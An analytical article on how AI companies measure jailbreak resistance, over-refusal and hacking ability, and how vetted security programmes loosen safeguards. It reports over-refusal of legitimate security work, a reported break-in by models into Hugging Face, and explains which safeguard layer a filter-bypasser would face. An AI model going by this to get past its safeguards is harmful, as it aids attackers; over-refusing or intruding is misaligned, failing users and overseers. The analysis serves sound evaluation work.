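Testing a model on its own can give very different results from testing the product with its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) called the safeguards for that launch the company's "most robust yet". Two months later, OpenAI reported that Sol refused only 59% of the cyber jailbreak prompts. These statements are compatible because the July claim covered all the safeguards, while the 59% measured only the model. ExploitGym had already found with GPT-5.5 that OpenAI's default filters can stop most hacking runs before the model uses a single tool.

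OpenAI tests the model alone because it wants the model's own behaviour to be acceptable even if another layer fails. This is a sensible precaution, but the result is a poor estimate of what a customer can get from the whole product. Testing the whole product gives a better estimate, though it doesn't show which layer blocked a request, so a strong layer can mask a weak one.

One of Anthropic's outside partners tested Fable 5 with its safeguards on, sending single messages that asked for help planning a cyberattack, developing exploits or evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Comparing this result with Astra's 91.5% would be unfair to Astra, because Fable 5 had its classifiers and Astra didn't. OpenAI's attackers also wrote their prompts specifically to defeat GPT models, whereas Anthropic could have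 prepared for techniques that were already public.

Anthropic also runs a longer test, in which an automated attacker has 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and can rewind or start again whenever it's blocked. Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server, so Anthropic doesn't consider them representative of real use. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak of the full system on more complex and realistic tasks when it launched Fable 5.

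A single model can have many different refusal rates, because safeguards vary with how people access it and suspicious accounts face a stricter boundary. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its own website, where the company adds safety instructions, than through the API without such instructions. OpenAI's misalignment monitor doesn't cover Astra in one of the company's APIs, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In some uses of another API, the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation.

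### Counting refusals that shouldn't have happened

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on a jailbreak test, so companies also need to measure over-refusal. The basic method is to give the model requests that experts consider legitimate, preferably ones that look dangerous, and count how many it refuses.

In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests, up from 94.3% for Sol, and to 97.0% of dual-use requests, up from 91.1%. But it also wrongly refused 2.2% of benign requests, twice Sol's rate of 1.1%. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found a similar trade-off when it tested versions with safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but allowed only 95.3% of the benign ones, compared with 99%.

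These results don't transfer directly to hacking, but they are a reason to be careful with broader averages. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra is safer than Sol with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. That may be true across all subjects, but over-refusal got slightly worse in biology, and security could be another exception.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI reports an average safety score from 0 (clearly disallowed behaviour) to 1 (safe behaviour). It takes examples from eight sources, including real chats and simulated agent tasks, and gives each source equal weight. A model can score high and still over-refuse, since declining a legitimate request isn't unsafe. OpenAI checks for over-refusal separately by measuring how much defensive work Astra completes at different access levels.

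Anthropic's low over-refusal figures are weak evidence of how often Fable's cyber classifiers stop harmless work. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but Mythos is the version with the more permissive safeguards. The figure of under 5% of sessions for Fable 5 includes interventions on biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and it doesn't separate justified interventions from mistaken ones. The share of harmless security requests that the classifiers block would be more useful to a security team.

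Even that share would depend on what counts as a mistake. Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". The classifiers are meant to block all exploit development, so when Fable blocks the shop developer's request for proof that the password page is unsafe, the block would not count as a false positive, though from the developer's side it is still an over-refusal. A classifier could therefore have a false-positive rate of zero while blocking every professional who asks for an exploit.

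## Who is given a version that refuses less?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run vetted-access programmes for security workers whose requests the public models refuse. What an approved applicant gets depends on the company, the model and often whether the applicant is a business or an individual.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme on 5 February 2026, alongside a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) presents it as a pilot to speed up defensive work. Individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer safeguards on security tasks. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, the check used a photo of a government ID, which the verification company Persona processed. A few organisations got more permissive models.

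OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) came out on 14 April, a week after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. It announced that OpenAI was expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the general model GPT-5.4 with further training for security work. OpenAI limited this version to customers in the highest tiers, starting with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

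GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how three levels of access changed the answers to the same requests. The first request was for a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw in React, which many websites use. At the ordinary level, GPT-5.5 either was blocked or offered safer help, such as a tool to check for affected versions. With trusted access, it built a vulnerable test server and an exploit that worked on it. The next request was to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the software for it.

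OpenAI chose these examples, so they show where it wanted the boundaries to be, not how reliably the models keep to them. The second request didn't show that the asker had permission to attack the website. GPT-5.5-Cyber relied on OpenAI having checked the customer beforehand and on the customer being honest about the target.

### Blue removes filters, Red adds retrained models

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue mostly changes the software around the model. OpenAI wrote that Blue removes the outer filters that ordinary users face, so refusals depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's own training. Sol still refuses some routine professional work, such as penetration testing of live systems.

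Red customers can use models that OpenAI has retrained to accept more of that work. One of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of a set of advanced requests of the riskiest kind, compared with 2% for Sol under Blue. Blue is meant for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins, so the low score doesn't show that it's useless for that purpose.

OpenAI is inconsistent about how many safeguards Blue removes. In the same August post, it wrote both that Blue "removes those guardrails" and that Blue comes with safeguards tailored to defensive work. On its current help page, OpenAI warns that Daybreak doesn't remove all safeguards or all refusals, and describes Blue as giving "more precise safeguards". Most likely, OpenAI replaces the general filters with narrower ones.

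The colours also no longer match the two methods exactly. Red, which gives access to the retrained models, now also reduces refusals on OpenAI's general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

### More capable, less restricted or both?

A customer might want a Cyber model because it is better at security work or just because it refuses less often. OpenAI has claimed both advantages for most of its Cyber models, with a clear exception in May.

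| Model | Announced in 2026 | OpenAI's description | Evidence or example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | More capable and less restricted | Can analyse compiled programs without their source code |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | 7 May | Mainly less restricted | Not expected to beat GPT-5.5 on every test |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | 22 June | More capable and less restricted | 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5 |
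| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August | More capable at certain tasks and less restricted | Ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on two tests, behind on two |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | More capable, and trained to stay within its assigned scope | Ahead of GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks |

OpenAI wrote that the May preview was "primarily trained to be more permissive". Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced a full version that was also more capable. Besides the gain on ExploitGym, the full version scored 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, compared with 63.1% for GPT-5.5. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, it scored 85.6%, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

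Refusals lower a model's score, so these gains could come partly from fewer refusals rather than greater skill. The preview would be a useful comparison because it was also permissive but without much of the extra skill. However, OpenAI compared the full version only with GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.6-Cyber's results were mixed. It scored higher than Sol on ExploitGym and on a test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. It scored lower on a test that also graded written reports, which OpenAI attributes to the model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. It also scored lower on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. Axios called the model a "more cyber-permissive version" of Sol, which is fair but leaves out the gains on specialised tasks.

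GPT-6 Cyber is still permissive, although OpenAI emphasizes this less in its description. Shao reports that OpenAI trains its Cyber models to improve their security skills and to refuse fewer dual-use tasks.

### Who could get what by late November

Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. In April, it invited verified individuals to ask for higher tiers, and in August it still said individuals could be approved for Red. By late November, only businesses could apply for Red through the ordinary route.

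Blue approval lowers refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, but not on OpenAI's best models. A Blue user gets a less restricted GPT-6 Astra only inside an organisation that also has Red approval, and a less restricted GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself. OpenAI reported Astra's ExploitBench score under Daybreak Blue, but a freelance researcher with Blue approval would normally get Astra with standard safeguards. Shao reported in early November that OpenAI was widening early tests of Astra through Blue, including to individual researchers, so some people may have a less restricted version than the general rules suggest.

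According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation must fill in a form, pass Persona's check of the business and then pass OpenAI's own review. Red customers must use single sign-on, which lets an employer control its staff's logins centrally. They can all use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which by default accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses. After approval, an administrator must still turn on the reduced refusals, and people using Codex through a ChatGPT login must also turn them on themselves.

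Suppose the online shop from the earlier example hires a security firm to test its password page. OpenAI lets customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, so the job seems to qualify. But OpenAI also limits Daybreak to internal work, excluding "externally offered security services", and has a separate partner programme for outward-facing work. A small testing firm could reasonably be unsure which rules apply to it.

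### Anthropic's small circle and its wider products

Anthropic began with far fewer customers. Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software, had roughly 50 partners in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and many maintain software that other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

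In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no AI company yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model. Fable 5, released later that month, only partly solved this problem, because its safeguards also blocked professionals, who still needed another way to get access.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program reduces the blocks on its Opus and Sonnet models for approved organisations. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026), Anthropic promised to loosen those blocks further and extend the programme to Mythos-class models. It planned to start with defensive tasks, such as checking whether a reported flaw is real. Approved teams would then get some of Mythos's abilities without joining Glasswing.

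Anthropic also offers Mythos 5 without letting customers talk to it. From 21 August, any customer on an Enterprise plan could have the model scan their code through a product called Claude Security. The customer picks a code repository and receives a list of flaws, each with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. Customers can't ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. They make the repairs with whichever model they already have, and a person has to approve every patch.

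Anthropic argues that direct access to the model carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer it. That seems right, and the design gives a company with an Enterprise plan much of what it needs without requiring proof of good intentions. But a list of flaws is also useful to attackers. The arrangement is safest if customers scan only code they own, as Anthropic intends, though many companies' code includes open-source software that thousands of others also run.

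Security vendors are building Mythos 5 into their own products. OpenAI had started a similar partner programme with GPT-5.5 in June. In that programme, only the vendors use the model directly, but their customers benefit from it.

### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners. The program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026), Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, described early access as an "adaptation window" in which defenders can strengthen their systems before attackers get similar tools.

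The programme first offered Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a relatively cheap model for scanning large amounts of code. Partners use it with CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing flaws. Google later added a less restricted version of Gemini 4 Argon, its strongest model.

Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each organisation's security history and ethical record. Partners may use the models for authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis, if the purpose is defence or academic research. Only their internal security teams may have access, and partners must track which employees use the models and how. It's unclear whether Argon carries extra conditions, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber does.

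### The terms side by side

The table shows the main published terms. The list of blocked work for Blue comes from OpenAI's May description of trusted access, written before the tier had its current name.

| Programme | Who qualifies | Checks on applicants | What approval unlocks | What stays blocked or forbidden | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses and governments | Identity or business verification, then OpenAI's review | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Stealing credentials, deploying malware, attacking other people's systems | OpenAI monitors use |
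| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses, with a few individual exceptions | Business verification and a separate eligibility decision | Fewer refusals on the Astra models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval | Unauthorised work and some high-risk requests | OpenAI monitors use, with extra requirements for API customers whose data it doesn't retain |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Organisations responsible for critical software or infrastructure | Anthropic's selection and security requirements | Direct use of Mythos | Openly malicious work | Anthropic keeps data for 30 days, with some exceptions |
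| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Teams doing legitimate security work | Application to Anthropic | Fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet, with Mythos-class access planned in August | Prohibited uses, such as ransomware | Anthropic enforces its usage policy |
| Google, Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators and other trusted partners | Background check on the organisation | Cyber versions of Gemini and, according to Shao, Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails | Work outside the permitted purposes, and any sharing or resale | Partners track their employees' use |

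### How fast defenders need the models

OpenAI makes its fullest argument for broad access in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from April. The company expects advanced hacking ability to spread beyond a few American companies whatever those companies do, and points out that criminals can already do damage with weaker models. On this view, keeping the best tools from most defenders wastes the short period in which they could be ahead of attackers.

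Anthropic agrees that the period is short. In June it predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and might release them without protections against misuse. But it concluded that it should begin with the software whose failure would hurt the most people. If a browser maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people outside Glasswing.

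Giving access to a small group of partners works well for widely used software, but a browser company won't check a shop's own password page. Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations and people would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners at the time, so the group would have to grow roughly a thousandfold.

Finding flaws faster also helps only if somebody fixes them, and both companies say that fixing them is now the bottleneck. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects, which found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Giving powerful models to thousands more people could send those developers more reports than they can handle. In response, OpenAI pays security experts to check the reports and patches before they reach the maintainers,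 and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. The bottleneck is a good reason to fund repairs, but the shop's developer can fix the code they check the same afternoon, so it is a weak reason to stop them from checking it.

### Small and foreign defenders

Small organisations may struggle to use these models even when they qualify for access. OpenAI says that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities couldn't run them on their own, and it plans to reach them through security vendors and government-backed programmes. OpenAI's *Daybreak* says the company is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits. Credits help with the cost, but a hospital without a security team still needs somebody to act on the results.

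Access through vendors makes OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions more similar. A few companies can use the model directly, while many more receive patches and alerts from it. Independent researchers benefit least, because they often ask questions that vendors did not anticipate when building their products.

Whether foreign defenders get access depends partly on diplomacy, which attackers don't have to wait for. By late June, OpenAI had agreed trusted-access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, and was also working with the British government. The list included no government in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Companies there may still get access, and Anthropic says it wants to extend Glasswing to many more places.

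### Stolen and misused accounts

Every approved account is worth stealing, and broad access creates more of them. Suppose each account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is then about 18% with 200 accounts and over 99% with 5,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the added risk of broad access, because a single Glasswing partner could have hundreds of employees using the model.

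OpenAI responds by matching the checks to the danger. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says access should reach defenders broadly but "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". A thief who takes over an individual's Blue account should get much less than one who gets into a Red organisation. Since 1 September, individuals in Daybreak have also had to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful. If OpenAI suspects abuse, it can demand a new login, cut the account's quota, move it to a lower tier or remove access.

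These measures are less effective against an approved person who decides to misuse the model. Identity checks may deter abuse and help investigators, but they can't predict what someone will do once approved. Companies therefore also have to monitor use, which conflicts with some customers' wish for privacy. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't retain, because it can see less of what they are doing.

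The model can also cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber less than three weeks after it admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It acknowledged that reduced safeguards increase the risk from misaligned models as well as from misuse. It strongly encouraged but did not require Daybreak customers to let a second system review risky actions in Codex. It also advised them to keep the work off the open internet.

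### Who counts as a defender?

OpenAI wrote in April that it didn't think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria and automated checks instead. But its current criteria include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which requires judgment, and approval isn't automatic. At least for their strongest models, OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices now differ less than their arguments do. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of selected customers, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

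Anthropic and Google select partners more openly. Choosing them by how many people an attack would affect is defensible, but it favours large, established organisations. Google's interest in an applicant's "record of ethical operations" could count against researchers who have angered a software company by publishing flaws in its products. All three companies also sell security products, so they are choosing among customers and sometimes competitors.

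Governments also influence who gets access. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in June, the US government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners and knew who they were, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Anthropic is working with the same government to expand Glasswing. Officials may know about threats that a company can't see, and they are accountable to voters. But they can also exclude foreign defenders for reasons that have little to do with security. The export-control order that took Fable 5 offline in June also covered Mythos 5, so defenders approved by Anthropic could still lose access to it.

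## Do the capability scores and the refusal rates describe the same product?

No, and neither of GPT-6 Astra's two best-known figures describes the version that ordinary customers get. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI ran that test at an access level meant for approved defenders. OpenAI measured the 91.5% refusal rate without the filters that surround the model in ChatGPT. Lesser-known figures in the safeguards chapter of Astra's system card come closer to what a paying customer would see.

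### Astra at two levels of access

These figures are completion rates, the share of requests that a model carries out instead of refusing. To check that its safeguards weren't blocking useful defensive work, OpenAI tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, under both ordinary access and Daybreak Blue, the first tier for approved defenders.

| Type of request | Sol, ordinary access | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
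|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks with the owner's permission) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Finding, analysing and patching flaws | Below 100% | 100% | Below 100% | 100% |

With ordinary access, Astra carries out about 2.4% of requests for proof that a flaw can be exploited, compared with more than 90% with Blue.

Suppose the shop developer had switched from Sol to Astra in September, hoping that a stronger model would prove whether the password page was unsafe. The chance of getting the proof would have gone down, from very low to slightly lower. Astra is much better than Sol at writing exploits, but the public gets even less of that skill from Astra than it got from Sol. (The rates depend on which requests OpenAI chose, so 2.4% isn't the chance that any particular request gets through.)

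### The requests that Blue doesn't unlock

Another OpenAI test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, covers riskier requests, such as chaining several exploits, getting around a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. OpenAI published the first results in August 2026, when it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, and added Astra's result in September.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
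|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue raised Sol's completion of exploit proofs by 85 percentage points but Sol's result on this test by only half a point. This is probably because Blue loosens the outer filters, which block many exploit proofs the model would otherwise write, while the model's own training makes it refuse nearly all of the advanced requests.

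Even the specialist models differ in which requests they refuse. OpenAI showed how four versions responded to a request for a tool that gets around a Mac's password protections to read browser data. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, but GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did Sol with and without Blue. So a professional tester who is told that a version is "less restricted" still needs to know which kinds of request it accepts.

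### What a buyer can infer from 100%

OpenAI says in a single sentence of its 1 September post that Astra's results reflect Blue access. That sentence comes after the results on ExploitBench and on the newer test set with the same design. Later in the post, OpenAI describes Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system, and it's unclear whether the sentence applies to those too.

OpenAI published the system card, the longest and most technical of the three documents, two days later. It describes ExploitBench's targets, tools and scoring at length, but the most important qualification, the access level, is not given in the text for this or any other hacking test. OpenAI also gives the 100% in the opening of the launch announcement, alongside scores for mathematics and puzzle-solving, without an access level beside it.

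Most approved defenders couldn't get the tested version at first either. Axios reported that a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme would receive Astra before ChatGPT customers did. According to the system card, OpenAI initially applied its full production cyber safeguards to these organisations and reserved advanced security work for a small group of early testers.

An ordinary buyer can infer from the 100% score that the model has the skill. Approved users may be able to use it, and so may anyone who steals an approved account or gets past the filters. This is useful to know for anyone who runs software that people might attack, even if they never buy Astra.

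The buyer can't infer from the score that Astra will write exploits for them. They also can't infer how well Astra would review their code, because ExploitBench describes each flaw to the model and doesn't test whether it can find one.

### Is it enough to say that the versions differ?

The companies can argue that the two claims can't contradict each other because they concern different configurations. This defence works for exploit proofs, which Astra will write as Blue but not as the public product.

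It works less well for the 91.5%, because that test left out the outer filters and Blue also removes or narrows them. The two headline scores may therefore come from nearly the same version of Astra. If so, they are compatible mainly because the requests differ. A model can refuse most of the jailbreak prompts, which are requests for help that OpenAI's policy forbids, and still attempt nearly all of the ExploitBench tasks, which involve exploiting known flaws in a test environment.

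This makes the 91.5% less reassuring than it looks. It measures how reliably Astra stays within its trained limits, and those limits seem to allow most exploit proofs. If Blue works for Astra as OpenAI described it for Sol, someone who got past the outer filters could get the model to write most exploit proofs without having to overcome its training. The filters, which the 91.5% doesn't cover, would then be the main restriction on public users getting those proofs. OpenAI did test the filters and the model together before the release, but it described the results in words instead of giving a headline number.

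The defence fails when someone repeats a score without the configuration. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* cited Astra's scores of 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym as evidence that it "drastically outperforms" Sol. The article also reported that exploit creation was blocked for now. Both statements were right, but readers had to work out for themselves that the scores couldn't describe the version with the block.

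Even without a footnote, readers can tell that Astra's 42.4% score on ExploitGym and its refusal rate come from different versions of the model. ExploitGym's tasks require a model to write exploits. A version that completes only 2.4% of requests for exploit proofs couldn't solve 42.4% of ExploitGym's tasks if it refused them about as often.

According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, OpenAI's launch page compares Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's public model. But on tests such as ExploitGym, the Claude scores come from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, and OpenAI discloses this only in a footnote.

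OpenAI made the fairer choice by comparing versions of the models that most buyers can't get. If it had tested the versions on general sale, Fable's classifiers would have blocked much of the work, and Astra would have won easily for a reason unrelated to skill. But the labelling is a problem, because the scores appear next to the names of the products on general sale.

### A completed request isn't a successful attack

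Completion rates are also easy to mistake for success rates. OpenAI describes its test as a measure of how often a model will respond to the requests, so GPT-5.6-Cyber's 95% measures its willingness, not how often its attacks work.

In OpenAI's August results, the model that refused nearly all advanced requests scored higher on a test of exploit writing. Sol with Blue completed 2% of those requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Yet Sol scored higher on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns.

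The share of requests that end in a working exploit is roughly the completion rate multiplied by the success rate among the requests the model attempts. If 60% of the exploit proofs that Astra writes worked (an invented figure), about 55% of requests would produce a working exploit with Blue (0.92 × 0.6), and about 1.4% would with ordinary access. OpenAI presents its 92% completion rate as a check on whether safeguards get in the way, so it can't be used as the success rate.

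### Refusals counted as failures

Benchmark scores also mix ability with refusal. If a model refuses a task and the tester marks it as failed, the score understates what the model can do. One of Astra's biology tests shows how large this effect can be.

The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in writing. Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of danger, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted those questions as correct, the score rose to 90.00%.

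The percentages correspond to 38 and 54 questions, so Astra seems to have held back on 16. There are three ways to score them:

- Counted as failures, they give 38 out of 60, or 63%.
- Left out, they give 38 out of 44, or 86%. SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, scores refusals this way.
- Counted as successes, they give 54 out of 60, or 90%. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that Astra knew every answer it withheld.

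The last two methods both put Astra above 80%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on that generous assumption. The adjustment doesn't always lift a score past the threshold. On another biology test, about fixing errors in published lab procedures, it raised Astra's score from 41.36% to 45.37%, but the threshold was 54%.

Adjusted scores can also overstate ability, since a model that refused every question would get 100%. OpenAI reports that Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes the very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

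OpenAI makes no such adjustment to its hacking scores. An adjustment couldn't raise the ExploitBench score, which is already perfect, but it could raise the ExploitGym score. If Astra refused 8% of the ExploitGym tasks, the same share of exploit proofs that it leaves undone with Blue, leaving those tasks out would raise its score from 42.4% to about 46%, and counting them as successes would raise it to about 50%. A difference of that size could change the order of models with close scores.

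Some individual results are ambiguous for the same reason. In one set of tests by Irregular, the outside security firm, Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws and 100% on simulated network attacks, but only 52% on evasion (hiding from a system's defences). Astra may be worse at evasion, or it might well have learned to refuse such tasks, and the published average doesn't separate the two explanations.

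OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, so the missing correction for refusals couldn't have made that rating too low. It could matter more for a model just below that level, such as a cheaper version of Astra, if refusals lowered its scores.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic avoids much of this confusion by giving the two versions different names. In November, headlines in Help Net Security and SecurityWeek credited Mythos 5.2 with better bug hunting, and an informed reader could tell from the name that the claim wasn't about the public version.

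In its one-line description of the 5.2 launch, Anthropic credits Fable with advances in coding, finance and the sciences but does not mention security. By then, organisations could at least apply for Mythos, the version behind the security claims, through the Cyber Verification Program.

Anthropic's product page gives only the Mythos scores for security work, so Fable's buyers still don't learn how good their version is at it. The best guide is that Fable 5 roughly tied with the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Fable 5.2 may do better, because Anthropic has loosened some of its limits since June.

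In early testing, Fable 5.2, the public version, blocked 55% fewer requests than the previous model, and Anthropic considers its protections no weaker, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. If the previous model had blocked 200 requests, Fable 5.2 would have blocked 90.

That is good news for defenders if the other 110 were harmless. But a classifier's block rate falls whether it wrongly blocks less harmless work or misses more attacks, so the claim that the safeguards are equally strong needs separate evidence. The 55% figure also doesn't show how much of the newly allowed work involves security, or whether any of it is exploit development, which Anthropic blocked in earlier versions of Fable.

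### Gemini 4

Google's launch material is closer to OpenAI's. It uses one name for each model and reports scores without specifying the safeguards. Google DeepMind compares three of its Gemini 4 models with rival models on cybersecurity, and gives ExploitGym scores for two of the three, Carbon and Argon.

| Model | ExploitGym | SEC-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.8% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 42.0% | 83.4% |
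| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.5% | Not given |

Google's tables have a column for notes on how it ran each test. The notes specify the software or the subset of tasks for some of the coding and computer-use tests, but the column is empty for the cybersecurity tests.

Google apparently measured Gemini 4 Carbon's public capability scores with the safeguards off. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026), an article by the AI-assisted news outlet The Culled Criterion, reports that it did. The article is thin evidence by itself, but Google DeepMind (2026) wrote in July that it had stress-tested a smaller security model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, "without safety guardrails". Carbon also solved 54.8% of ExploitGym, which a model that refused to write exploits could hardly do.

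At first, Carbon's scores fairly accurately described the version its users had. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google was limiting access to vetted defenders for the time being. Google has since announced that Carbon is "now available". The same scores remain in the table, but they may no longer describe the version a typical user gets.

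Argon was released the same way. Selected defenders got it first, with access that *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) called guardrail-free. Google now sells Argon to ordinary subscribers as a model designed to refuse harmful requests. The page where it invites them to subscribe also shows the 42.0% score on ExploitGym.

The comparison with rivals is also weak because Google probably copied Astra's 42.4% from OpenAI. Android Central reported the same figure at Astra's launch, and Google said in July that it had taken competitors' results for another test from the companies themselves. If Google did the same here, the table compares Carbon without guardrails to Astra with whatever safeguards OpenAI left on. Carbon's 12.4-point lead looks too large for refusals to explain, unless Astra refused much more often than it does on exploit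 proofs. Argon and Astra are only 0.4 points apart, so a handful of refusals could reverse their order.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), like Anthropic's system card, covers hacking ability and misuse safeguards in separate chapters. A reader of only one chapter may not learn how much of the measured ability a subscriber can use.

### What a capability claim has to state

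The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to use test methods that match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). For a model like Astra, one result can't cover both. Testers should switch off the safeguards that a skilled misuser may get past, then test again with them on, because the expected user won't get past them.

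*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results both before and after adding safeguards. If a company tests a model only with safeguards on, the model may look safe because the safeguards work or because it is weak, which a later model won't be. Testing only with safeguards off shows what could go wrong, but not how likely those harms are to reach the public.

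A score for hacking ability is interpretable if the company states these facts next to it:

- the exact model, and which trained refusals, filters and monitors were active;
- who can use that configuration, and from what date;
- how many tasks the model refused, and whether those counted as failures, as successes or not at all;
- whether "completed" means that the model answered or that somebody ran the exploit and it worked;
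- the target's protections, the information and tools the model received, and the number of attempts;
- the configuration behind every rival's score in the same table;
- the result of the same test on the version that the public can buy.

OpenAI could have put most of what readers need to interpret Astra's perfect score in a short paragraph. It could have said that, with Daybreak Blue access, Astra ran its own code in at least one of five attempts on each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It could have added that Astra was given a description and the fix for each flaw, may have seen some of them in training, and carries out 2.4% of requests for exploit proofs with ordinary access. The only figure missing would be Astra's score on the same 41 flaws with ordinary access, which is the one a customer would most need.

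## Can outsiders confirm the capability claims, or are they marketing?

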